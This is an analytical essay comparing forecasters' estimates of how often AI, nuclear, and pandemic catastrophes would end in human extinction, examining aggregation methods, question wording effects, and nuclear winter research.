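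P(95% fall from AI) = P(10% fall) × P(AI is the cause | 10% fall) × P(95% fall | 10% fall caused by AI).

The last factor serves as the extinction ratio. The forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the definition of an AI catastrophe as one "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The first question measures a fall in population, so births can offset deaths, unlike in the tournament. This matters little for a disaster that kills within weeks, but over five years it would exclude some disasters that the tournament would count.

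*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by Tamay, the user who wrote the series, reports early results that gave more weight to forecasters with better track records. A "near extinction" was a catastrophe that also reduced the population by at least 95% within 25 years. The forecasters gave AI a 3.99% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1.88% chance of causing a near extinction, a ratio of 47%. (Hadshar rounds the second figure to 1.9%, which gives 48%.) The corresponding chances were 4.18% and 0.29% for nuclear war, a ratio of 6.9%, and 4.18% and 0.17% for biotechnology, a ratio of 4.1%.

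Newer forecasts for AI are lower. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% (309 forecasters). It gave 5% for a nuclear catastrophe in the same month (196 forecasters) and 7% for a biological one in September 2026 (166 forecasters). For a natural pandemic, it gave 1% in December 2024, when only 18 people had answered.

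The causes have more similar shares of future catastrophes. AI's share was 27% in October 2025, according to a list of related forecasts beside *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). Earlier that year, Metaculus gave nuclear war 22%, biotechnology 23% and natural pandemics 9%. In October 2025, a forecast shown beside an extinction question by another user, jzima (2017), gave a 33% probability of a 10% fall in population from any cause. Multiplying these figures gives the last two columns below.

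| Danger | Share of catastrophes | 95% fall, given a catastrophe | Implied chance of catastrophe | Implied chance of 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 27% | 30% | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 7.6% | 0.53% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 7.3% | 0.36% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 1% | 3.0% | 0.03% |

On these figures, the three man-made dangers are almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but AI is five to seven times as likely as either of the others to cause a 95% fall. Nearly all of that difference comes from the third question.

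Metaculus users' answers are fairly consistent with one another. Weighting each danger's chance of a 95% fall in population by its share of catastrophes gives 10.9% for these four dangers together, and users gave 10% when a separate question asked about catastrophes from any cause. The superforecasters' extinction medians were less consistent on a similar check.

Around October 2024, the Metaculus forecast on the AI question was 68%, from 226 forecasters. It later fell to 25% before reaching 30%, while copies of the nuclear and biological questions from mid-2025 onwards show the same 5% and 7%. We do not know whether early forecasters changed their minds or newcomers disagreed with them. Either way, the 30% is a poor guide to what Metaculus users will think next year.

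An answer to the AI question can be checked only if AI has already reduced the population by a tenth, so forecasters risk little by answering carelessly. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* summarises similar complaints from a commenter, Linch, who says that forecasters have no incentive to do well on such questions and that some have joked about giving low probabilities because they will receive no score if everyone is dead. The post also reports that the series implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population by 2100 on the community forecast, but 3.66% on Metaculus's own prediction, which weights forecasters by track record.

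### Why a 95% fall is far from extinction

A 95% fall from 8 billion leaves 400 million people, 80,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. On a logarithmic scale of survivors, this is only a fifth of the way from the smallest catastrophe to extinction. A 30% chance of such a fall is therefore compatible with a much lower extinction ratio.

In Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021), 44 people gave a 29% chance that extinction would follow a fall below 400 million, and a later listing gives 22%. Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* gave a 60.6% chance in June 2026 that humanity would recover if it survived those twenty years. Together, the two newer figures imply that such a fall would end in extinction within twenty years in 22% of cases and in recovery in 47%. In the other 31%, people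 would survive the first twenty years but fail to reach 5 billion by the year 3000.

lbiii asked whether AI would reduce the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold, before 2100. The answer from 76 people in October 2025 was 2%. Dividing this by the 8.9% implied for an AI catastrophe gives a ratio of 22%, between the superforecasters' 17.8% and the AI specialists' 25%.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because the Metaculus forecasts are inconsistent. If AI has a 2.7% chance of causing a 95% fall and a 2% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, about three quarters of its 95% falls would end in near-total extinction. AI also accounts for about three quarters of the 95% falls in the table above. Extinction should then follow at least 55% of such falls from all causes, but the forecast is 22%. Even if we attribute all of those extinctions to AI, its ratio is at most about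 9%. The forecasts therefore imply a ratio for AI of either 22% or at most 9%, depending on which question we trust, and few people answered either question.

The nuclear figures imply a much lower ratio. Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct* lists forecasts of a 37% chance that fewer than 400 million people would be alive fifty years after such a conflict, and a 4% chance of extinction. About one in nine of those population collapses would therefore end in extinction. Applying that share to the 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe causes a 95% fall in population gives an extinction ratio of roughly 0.5%, below the superforecasters' 1.9%.

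The 37% is hard to reconcile with the 5%. Ignoring the first question's longer period, both can be right only if fewer than about one nuclear catastrophe in seven involves more than 1,000 detonations. Metaculus users may believe this, but the two groups of forecasters more likely disagreed about the effects of a large nuclear war. If we used the 4% directly as the extinction ratio, it would be about twice the superforecasters' figure.

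Using a 95% fall as the endpoint instead of extinction probably makes the dangers look more alike than they are. A fall that large is six times as likely after an AI catastrophe as after a nuclear one. For extinction, the rough estimates are 9% or 22% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war, which makes the AI figure 18 or 44 times as high. If we use 4% for nuclear war, the AI figure is between two and six times as high.

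### Personal estimates and what they condition on

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the century to 2120 at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He intends these figures to show the right order of magnitude, and they allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make against the dangers. Extinction-to-catastrophe ratios can't be calculated from these figures without his estimates of catastrophe as well.

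They do set a lower limit on the ratio for engineered pandemics. A pandemic could hardly destroy humanity's potential without killing at least a tenth of the population, so nearly all of Ord's existential catastrophes from engineered pandemics should also meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. If he thought such a catastrophe was certain by 2120, the existential share would be 3.3%, and if he thought it had a 20% chance, the share would be 17%. He must therefore be more pessimistic about how such pandemics end than the superforecasters, whose ratio was 1.3%, unless most of his existential catastrophes are collapses that leave many survivors. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AI, which could take control permanently without killing many people.

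Ord estimates that AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while the superforecasters' estimates make it only five times as likely. Hadshar writes that they agree on the relative size of the dangers, with AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction and nuclear war roughly ten times as likely as natural dangers. Only the comparison between nuclear war and natural dangers is about right.

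Ord has explained how he arrived at some of his figures, and Aird (2020) quotes the explanation in a database of existential risk estimates that has a separate sheet for conditional probabilities. For nuclear war, Ord multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century by a 2% chance that it would be "the end of human potential". For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that humanity does not stay in charge of its future.

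Ord's conditional probabilities, 20% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, are almost the same as the superforecasters' ratios of 18% and 1.9%, but the AI match is a coincidence. His 20% is the chance of losing control once very intelligent AI exists, so its denominator includes all the futures in which AI does no harm. His nuclear figure is closer to an extinction ratio because a full-scale war would probably kill at least a tenth of humanity, although he also counts collapses from which the survivors never recover.

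Another figure in Aird's conditional sheet could be misread in the same way. In a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the mean probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", given that it exists at some point, was 18%. This is also the probability of a disaster given that a technology exists.

The lowest conditional estimate for nuclear war in Aird's database comes from the climate scientist Luke Oman. In 2012 he put the chance that no one would survive at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 in a scenario where a nuclear war sends 150 million tonnes of black carbon into the atmosphere. Aird thinks, but is not certain, that this estimate assumes such a war occurs. If so, it is between 185 and 1,850 times lower than the superforecasters' ratio for all nuclear catastrophes, most of which would presumably produce less smoke. Zero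 survivors is a stricter endpoint than the superforecasters' 5,000, but that probably explains little of the difference.

Aird had found no conditional estimates for pandemics by May 2020, when he last updated this version. He also warns that the estimates in the database are not very independent, because many of the estimators had talked to one another or seen one another's figures. Several estimates that favour AI therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent estimates would.

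The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated two levels of damage from AI. Hadshar lists the steps in his argument for the lower level. By 2070, he gives a 65% chance that people can affordably build AI systems with advanced abilities to plan and act strategically. Given that, he puts the chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them at 80%. He then gives 40% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than systems that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. If all this holds, the chance that some deployed systems seek power and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage is 65%. The product is

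0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135,

or about 14%. Carlsmith puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, so about 37% of the events at the lower level would lead to one.

Neither level depends on the number of deaths. A trillion dollars is about 1% of what the world produces in a year, so AI could do that much damage without killing anyone. This low threshold makes the share smaller than it would be if Carlsmith had started from the death of a tenth of humanity. The upper level raises the share, because it includes catastrophes that people survive. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% next to the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe, but dividing the tournament's extinction forecasts by it would make little sense.

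Someone sceptical about the overall danger from AI may still rank it above pandemics. In a reply to Ord that Aird lists, James Fodor puts existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05% and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. The AI figure is 250 times the pandemic figure, although it includes existential catastrophes short of extinction and covers only unaligned AI. Hadshar gives Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005%, probably by adding a percentage sign to the fraction 0.0005.

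### Recent panels and the public

Several newer exercises estimate only one of the two probabilities in the ratio or cover only one danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of potential precursors to existential risk. Its aggregate estimates were 2.2% for biological weapons and 2.6% for unintentional biological or chemical disasters. Individual estimates for the latter ranged from 0.8% to 10%. Estimates of precursors can at most be used for the ratio's denominator, the probability of catastrophe.

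Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024) collected forecasts from 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 million people, or about 0.1% of humanity. This threshold is much lower than the tournament's, so dividing an extinction forecast by the probability of such a catastrophe would give a lower ratio, even if the forecasters agreed about everything.

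In its adversarial collaboration on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely a set of outcomes was over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group, much closer than their disagreement about existential catastrophe would suggest. But these forecasts do not show what share of AI catastrophes would kill everyone, because someone who expects widespread misery and someone who expects extinction could give the same answer.

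The public seems to attribute a larger share of extinction risk to nuclear war than forecasters do. In a survey of 395 Americans that Aird lists, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction within 100 years was 5%. Respondents to the tournament's public survey gave nuclear war a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is 40% of that 5%. The superforecasters' forecast for extinction from nuclear war was 7% of their forecast for extinction from all causes. The comparison is rough because the 40% figure combines two surveys with different respondents and slightly different periods.

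### The estimates compared

AI has a higher ratio than nuclear war in every source that covers both, but engineered pandemics vary in rank. They rank above nuclear war in the 2008 survey and Metaculus's newest figures, but below it in Metaculus's older figures and among the tournament's superforecasters. Only the tournament's specialists gave them a higher ratio than AI. In the table, "no" means that a source's thresholds differ too much from the tournament's for a direct comparison.

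| Source and group | Date | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 10% killed | Under 5,000 alive | 17.8% | 1.9% | 1.3% | Baseline |
| Tournament, specialists | 2022 | 10% killed | Under 5,000 alive | 25% | 6.9% | 33% | Yes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | 2008 | 1 billion killed | Extinction | 100% | 10% | 20% | Roughly |
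| lbiii, with Metaculus's catastrophe forecasts | 2025 | Population falls 10% | Under 5,000 alive | 22% | | | Roughly |
| Tamay, weighted Metaculus forecasts | Undated | Population falls 10% | Population falls 95% | 47% | 6.9% | 4.1% | No |
| Metaculus, newest forecasts | 2025–2026 | Population falls 10% | Population falls 95% | 30% | 5% | 7% | No |
| Ord, on AI | 2020 | AI surpasses humanity | Humanity loses control of its future | 20% | | | No |
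| Ord, on nuclear war | 2020 | Full-scale war | End of human potential | | 2% | | No |
| Carlsmith | To 2070 | Over $1 trillion of damage | Existential catastrophe | 37% | | | No |
| Oman | 2012 | 150 million tonnes of black carbon | Nobody alive | | 0.001–0.01% | | No |

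## How aggregation and wording affect the ratio

Most of the ratios compared above divide one group median by another. The resulting ratio can differ widely from what the group's members believe, even if every member is consistent. It also depends on how well people estimate very small probabilities, and in one test, changing the wording changed their estimates by a factor of several hundred thousand.

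### Three forecasters and their ratios

Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities for the same danger.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The median forecasts are 2% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction, so the ratio of medians is 25%. This combines B's forecast of catastrophe with A's forecast of extinction, and it doesn't match any of the three forecasters' own ratios. The median of those ratios is 10%. The mean forecasts are 4.33% and 0.503%, which give a ratio of 11.6%.

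The median of the individual ratios tells us what share of catastrophes the middle member of the group expects to end in extinction. The ratio of means is the right answer for someone who trusts all three forecasters equally and wants to know how likely extinction would be after a catastrophe. It equals an average of the individual ratios, weighted by how likely each person thought a catastrophe was:

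(1% × 50% + 2% × 0.5% + 10% × 10%) / (1% + 2% + 10%) = 11.6%.

C has 77% of the weight, which is reasonable because a catastrophe would be evidence that C had understood the danger better than A or B. This weighting also means a few very worried people can dominate the result. The ratio of medians is less affected by them and can be calculated from published figures alone, but it only compares the group's two headline forecasts and is not anyone's estimate of what would follow a catastrophe.

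If every forecaster is consistent, the ratio of medians must lie between the lowest and highest individual ratios, which here are 0.5% and 50%. If we keep the same six numbers but change who gave which extinction forecast, the median of the individual ratios can be 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, while the ratio of medians is always 25%. We therefore can't infer from the tournament's published medians what its typical participant thought about this share.

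The geometric mean avoids the problem because the ratio of two geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios, 6.3% in this example, regardless of who gave which forecast. But a single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, and several forecasts in the tournament are zero.

### Pairing each person's forecasts

FRI has published the participants' individual forecasts, so a better calculation could use each person's final forecasts of catastrophe and extinction for the same danger and date, leaving out anyone who answered only one of the questions. For engineered pathogens, both forecasts would have to come from the post-tournament survey, which only seven biorisk experts answered.

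Some pairs of answers may be inconsistent, with extinction rated as more likely than catastrophe, perhaps because of a typing error or a misread question. These pairs give ratios above 100%. One participant later recalled other careless answers, in which people rated an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. The analyst should count the inconsistent pairs and give results with and without them. Simply deleting them would bias the result downwards, because it would remove careless answers that produce very high ratios but keep those that produce very low ones.

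Analysts also need a rule for zeros. If a respondent gives 0% for extinction and 2% for catastrophe, the ratio is zero and belongs in the calculation. If a respondent gives 0% for both, the ratio is undefined, and the analyst can only report how many respondents gave that answer.

Studies should report the distribution of individual ratios, including the quartiles and the number of people whose ratio is below 1% or above 50%. A median of 18% could come from broad agreement, or from a group split between people who think some survivors are almost certain and people who think survival is almost impossible. In the first case we would look for evidence about the size of the ratio, and in the second for the source of the disagreement.

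The most useful comparison would be between each person's ratio for AI and their ratio for nuclear weapons. Karger suggests to Rodriguez and Harris that a participant's estimates for different dangers may be correlated because of a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who thinks the world is fragile may expect every catastrophe to spread further, and so have high ratios for all dangers. Comparing two ratios from the same person would largely remove this influence. If most participants had a higher ratio for AI, that would be much stronger evidence of a real difference than the group medians.

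Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether people's disagreement about extinction came from disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe or about what would follow one. The published studies of the individual forecasts cover only extinction and how much people disagreed about it.

### Zeros and the spread of forecasts

Of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Of the 161 forecasts for nuclear weapons, ten were zero, eight of them from superforecasters. Five superforecasters gave zero for extinction from any cause. They probably meant that the chance was negligible, since they could hardly have been certain that no asteroid or war would cause extinction. A median can include these zeros without a guess at the intended numbers, because they only need to be ranked lowest. Leaving them out raises the extinction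 median and therefore the ratio.

The nonzero forecasts, converted from annual risks, ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 92% for AI and from 1 in a trillion to 50% for nuclear weapons. Extremes like these depend on single people, but the spread is still very large without them. The annual risk at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the risk at the 5th percentile for AI and 5,760 times for nuclear weapons, so participants disagreed far more about extinction from AI.

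AI specialists disagreed less about 2100 than these figures suggest. Nearly all of them put the chance of extinction from AI by then between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, while two gave far lower estimates. Their forecasts for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. The nuclear specialists disagreed slightly more about nuclear weapons than about AI, but there were only about 14 of them.

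The ranking of the two dangers also reverses at the bottom of the range. At the 5th percentile, the annual risk of extinction was seven times higher for nuclear weapons than for AI, while at the 95th percentile it was eleven times higher for AI. The most optimistic participants may have thought that AI would never be able to kill people on such a scale, whereas nuclear weapons already can. If so, they gave AI a low chance of catastrophe, and their low extinction estimates don't imply a low ratio.

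Formal models don't necessarily produce more agreement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Each estimate was the product of the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that it would escape control, but the two differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

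A median can be stable even when forecasters disagree widely, because its stability depends on how closely the answers cluster around the middle. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. That interval measures how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, not how close the median is to the truth.

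The method of combining forecasts matters more. The table shows the annual risk of extinction from 2023 to 2100 forecast by all participants combined, excluding zeros.

| Method | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI as a multiple of nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

For each danger, the highest extinction forecast from the three methods is about 22 times the lowest, but the forecast for AI is six to ten times the forecast for nuclear weapons under every method. The higher extinction forecast for AI therefore does not result from using medians. The ratios could still change a lot, because the catastrophe forecasts in their denominators would change too. The mean extinction forecast is nine times the median for AI and sixteen times the median for nuclear weapons. Catastrophe forecasts are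 larger and have less room to be skewed upwards, so ratios of means would probably be higher than ratios of medians, perhaps more so for nuclear weapons.

### Percentages and odds

All of this assumes that people's answers express what they believe. FRI tested that assumption on members of the public. In a survey of 912 American college graduates, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI then asked people from the same sample to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

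The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Estimates of catastrophe also fell sharply.

FRI changed two things at once, so we don't know how much of the fall came from using odds and how much from the examples. In a further experiment, researchers could ask for percentages after showing the same rare events, and for odds after showing only common ones, such as a die landing on five. The examples probably had a strong effect, since both new medians are close to the chance of a newborn becoming president.

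Neither set of answers looks like a considered opinion. The superforecasters put extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers alone at 0.0043%, about 650 times the public's new figure for all causes. Odds can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Some respondents may have entered a large X because they thought extinction was likely. The same work suggests that frequencies may still be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

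People seem to favour a few familiar numbers when they answer in percentages. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, the survey of 395 Americans mentioned earlier, the median chance of extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Taken literally, these medians imply a risk of 1% in the first half-century, 4% in the second and about 2% in each half-century after that. Respondents probably chose round numbers that increased with the time span, though they may have expected the risk to rise and then fall.

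Surveys that use percentages also give different results. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, over seven times the figure in FRI's survey, although the most common answer was about 1%.

FRI's experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the wording than the public. Many of the experts already had views about these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' extinction forecasts by a factor of 100 instead of 750,000, their median for AI would be 0.0038%. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on either group.

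### Why extinction forecasts may be more distorted

Even a huge distortion would leave the ratio unchanged if it changed both forecasts by the same factor. If the public's estimates of catastrophe from AI had fallen 600,000-fold, as their estimates of extinction from AI did, the ratio for AI would be the same in odds as in percentages. If the catastrophe estimates had fallen only 100,000-fold, the ratio would be one-sixth as large in odds as in percentages.

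Extinction forecasts will probably change more than catastrophe forecasts because they are smaller. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a finding from psychology that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance and extinction a 0.001% chance. If they report the first figure accurately but answer 1% for extinction, the smallest whole percentage above zero, the ratio rises from 0.02% to 20%. In a comment on Morris's post, Stan Pinsent argues that people round tiny probabilities up much more often than down, because they rarely think about events that unlikely. If so, taking the median would not cancel out the errors.

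The form of the distortion determines whether it could create a difference between dangers. Suppose people report the square root of the probability they have in mind, so that 0.01% becomes 1% and 1% becomes 10%. The reported ratio is then the square root of the true one. A true ratio of 1% would appear as 10% for every danger, however likely a catastrophe was. This distortion makes ratios too high and brings them closer together. Reversing it would reduce the superforecasters' ratio from 17.8% to 3.2% for AI and from 1.9% to 0.03% for nuclear weapons, so the AI ratio would be about 90 times the nuclear one instead of ten times.

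If people are unwilling to give a probability below some limit, such as 0.1%, two dangers with extinction risks of 0.1% and 0.01% will get the same extinction forecast, and the one with the less likely catastrophe will have the higher ratio. This would raise AI's ratio relative to the nuclear one, since the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But it could make AI's ratio at most 1.9 times the nuclear one (4% divided by 2.13%). It was actually nearly ten times as high, because the superforecasters' extinction forecasts were also five times higher for AI. A lower limit better explains the public's answers, which were 2% for both dangers.

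Forecasters may also have had a less extreme event in mind than the tournament's threshold, which is a population loss of 99.99994%. Vasco Grilo, in another comment on Morris's post, suspects that many were thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%. Suppose they all had in mind a loss of 99.9%, which leaves 8 million people. If we again assume that every tenfold drop in survivors is equally likely given the last, the ratios for fewer than 5,000 survivors would be about 2.7% for AI and 0.02% for nuclear weapons. The misunderstanding would have made both ratios much too high and hidden most of the difference between them.

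Grilo proposes that FRI ask about intermediate losses and break the path to extinction into several questions, which he expects would produce much lower forecasts. This might replace one bias with another, because people who are unsure of a conditional probability often answer close to 50%. Someone who knew nothing about any of the dangers and gave 50% to each of six tenfold drops in population would arrive at a ratio of 1.6%, close to the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. A low ratio from this method would therefore not necessarily be better informed.

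Pinsent suggests a simpler approach, which is to show people what their answers imply and let them revise. In the tournament, FRI could have told each participant, for example, "you think that 18% of AI catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive". Those who found this absurd could have changed their extinction or catastrophe forecast, and the rest would have confirmed a number that we now have to infer. According to Morris, FRI's plans include asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known.

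Wording can affect answers about some dangers more than others, even when people don't misjudge small numbers. Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI, although FRI's respondents had given the two the same probability. People who must pick one cause may choose the most familiar, and they don't have to decide how much more likely it is.

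### Earlier estimates and recruitment

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may also make the ratio differ between dangers. The tournament's background material on AI listed earlier estimates of 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 0–10%, 0.05% and 5%. The AI specialists' median forecast for extinction was 3%. Some of the earlier estimates, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, were for existential catastrophe rather than extinction. Participants who anchored on those would have made their extinction forecasts too high, and there were far fewer estimates of catastrophe to influence the ratio's denominator.

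Using Ord's estimates as starting points could raise extinction forecasts for AI in particular, unlike a general bias towards high numbers. His estimate for nuclear war was 0.1%, a hundredth of his estimate for AI, so anyone who started from his figures would have given very different extinction forecasts for the two dangers.

The superforecasters' answers don't follow such figures closely. Their median for AI was one-thirteenth of the 5% that appeared four times in the list. Their median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1/330 of Ord's 3.3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. FRI asked them about pathogens in separate surveys, where they may have seen different material, but if Ord's figures had determined their ratios, the ratio for engineered pathogens would have been well above the one for nuclear war. Anchoring may also have held some forecasts down. One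 participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, thought others treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and did not want to go above it.

Recruitment explains the experts' high forecasts better than it explains their ratios. A large share of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is very unlikely seldom choose such work. The high dropout rate may have added to this effect if the experts who stayed for months were those who took the arguments for extinction most seriously.

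On the other hand, people may worry about a danger because they have studied it, so a connection with existential-risk work does not show that their forecasts are too high. The AI specialists' ratio was not much higher than the superforecasters', so if recruitment affected their views on AI, it seems to have mainly affected how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Recruitment could explain more of the biorisk experts' much higher ratio, but it can't explain why the superforecasters, few of whom came from existential-risk circles, had a much higher ratio for AI than for nuclear weapons.

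## Why nuclear war would probably leave survivors

We can check the superforecasters' nuclear ratio of 1.9% against physical research as well as other forecasts. Nuclear war would most plausibly kill nearly everyone through a sequence of events in which explosions set cities on fire, soot rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight, crops fail in the cold, trade and government break down, and the scattered survivors die out. Scientists have modelled the steps from soot to harvests in some detail, but they know less about the fires and very little about the final steps, which matter most for extinction.

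### From explosions to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia's team used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would remain in six nuclear war scenarios. The wars put between 5 and 150 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere. The first five are between India and Pakistan. The last is between the United States and Russia, with bombs also hitting China, Japan and western Europe.

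| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Both, as a share of population | Left alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% | 6.4 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 15% | 5.7 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 23% | 5.2 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% | 4.5 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% | 4.0 billion |
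| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% | 1.0 billion |

The last two columns are calculated from the team's figures for a population of 6.7 billion. They count everyone without food as dead and may count some people twice. Five of the six wars meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, but even the worst leaves about 200,000 times as many people alive as the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000.

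The explosions alone would not cause a catastrophe in any of these wars. In the largest, they kill about 5% of the population, and only famine raises the death toll above 10%. A forecaster who doubts that nuclear winter is possible should therefore give low probabilities to both catastrophe and extinction, and much of the doubt cancels out in the ratio. This makes it harder to accept the suggestion that the specialists and superforecasters disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, because that disagreement should also have driven their catastrophe forecasts further apart. They may instead have disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter could become, or how well survivors would cope. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants thought a large number of weapons aimed at population centres could also cause a catastrophe, so they could have expected one without a nuclear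 winter.

The figure of 5.3 billion is the number of people who would have no food, not a forecast of deaths. Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food and that each one feeds as many of its people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, while the rest get nothing. It also assumed that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. The team left out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, as well as hardier crops and greenhouses, which would make it milder.

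The same amount of soot could cause a catastrophe or almost no famine, depending on how people use the remaining food. On these assumptions, 2.5 billion people would have no food after a war that produced 47 Tg of soot. But there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

In the 150 Tg war, sharing food equally would be fatal, because even with no waste and no animal feed, each person would get about 1,080 kilocalories a day, less than the 1,145 that a resting body uses. Unequal distribution would keep some people alive in this war, although it makes famine worse in the smaller ones. Harvests would keep shrinking after the second year, with crop production about 90% below normal in years three and four. By a rough calculation, a tenth of the world's 2010 food supply would feed about a billion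 people at the team's minimum intake.

### The dispute over soot

Everything in the table depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because no rain washes it out. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of this research requested by the US Congress, identifies fires and human behaviour as the most uncertain parts. Nobody knows well how much flammable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be removed by rain. The review committee did no modelling of its own and did not cover fallout. Its largest baseline scenario for future studies has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's team used for 150 Tg of soot.

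The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the famine estimates with modelling by Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that most studies agree that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether so much would get there. University scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross connects the laboratories' doubts to their interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. Some tournament participants suspected nuclear winter researchers of the opposite bias, because many of them have campaigned for arms control, but neither motive is evidence of how much soot would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war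 in 2027.

Recent forest fires in Canada and Australia confirm that sunlight can heat smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere, but they put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war above. If Reisner's team is right, many large wars would not count as catastrophes, and extinction would be even less likely.

The soot could also exceed 150 Tg. If all of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads produced soot at the same rate as the 4,400 in the 150 Tg war, the total would be about 430 Tg. This probably would not triple the cooling, because the National Academies' committee expects the loss of sunlight to level off once the smoke is thick enough. The 150 Tg war already lowers the average temperature over croplands by up to 14.8 °C.

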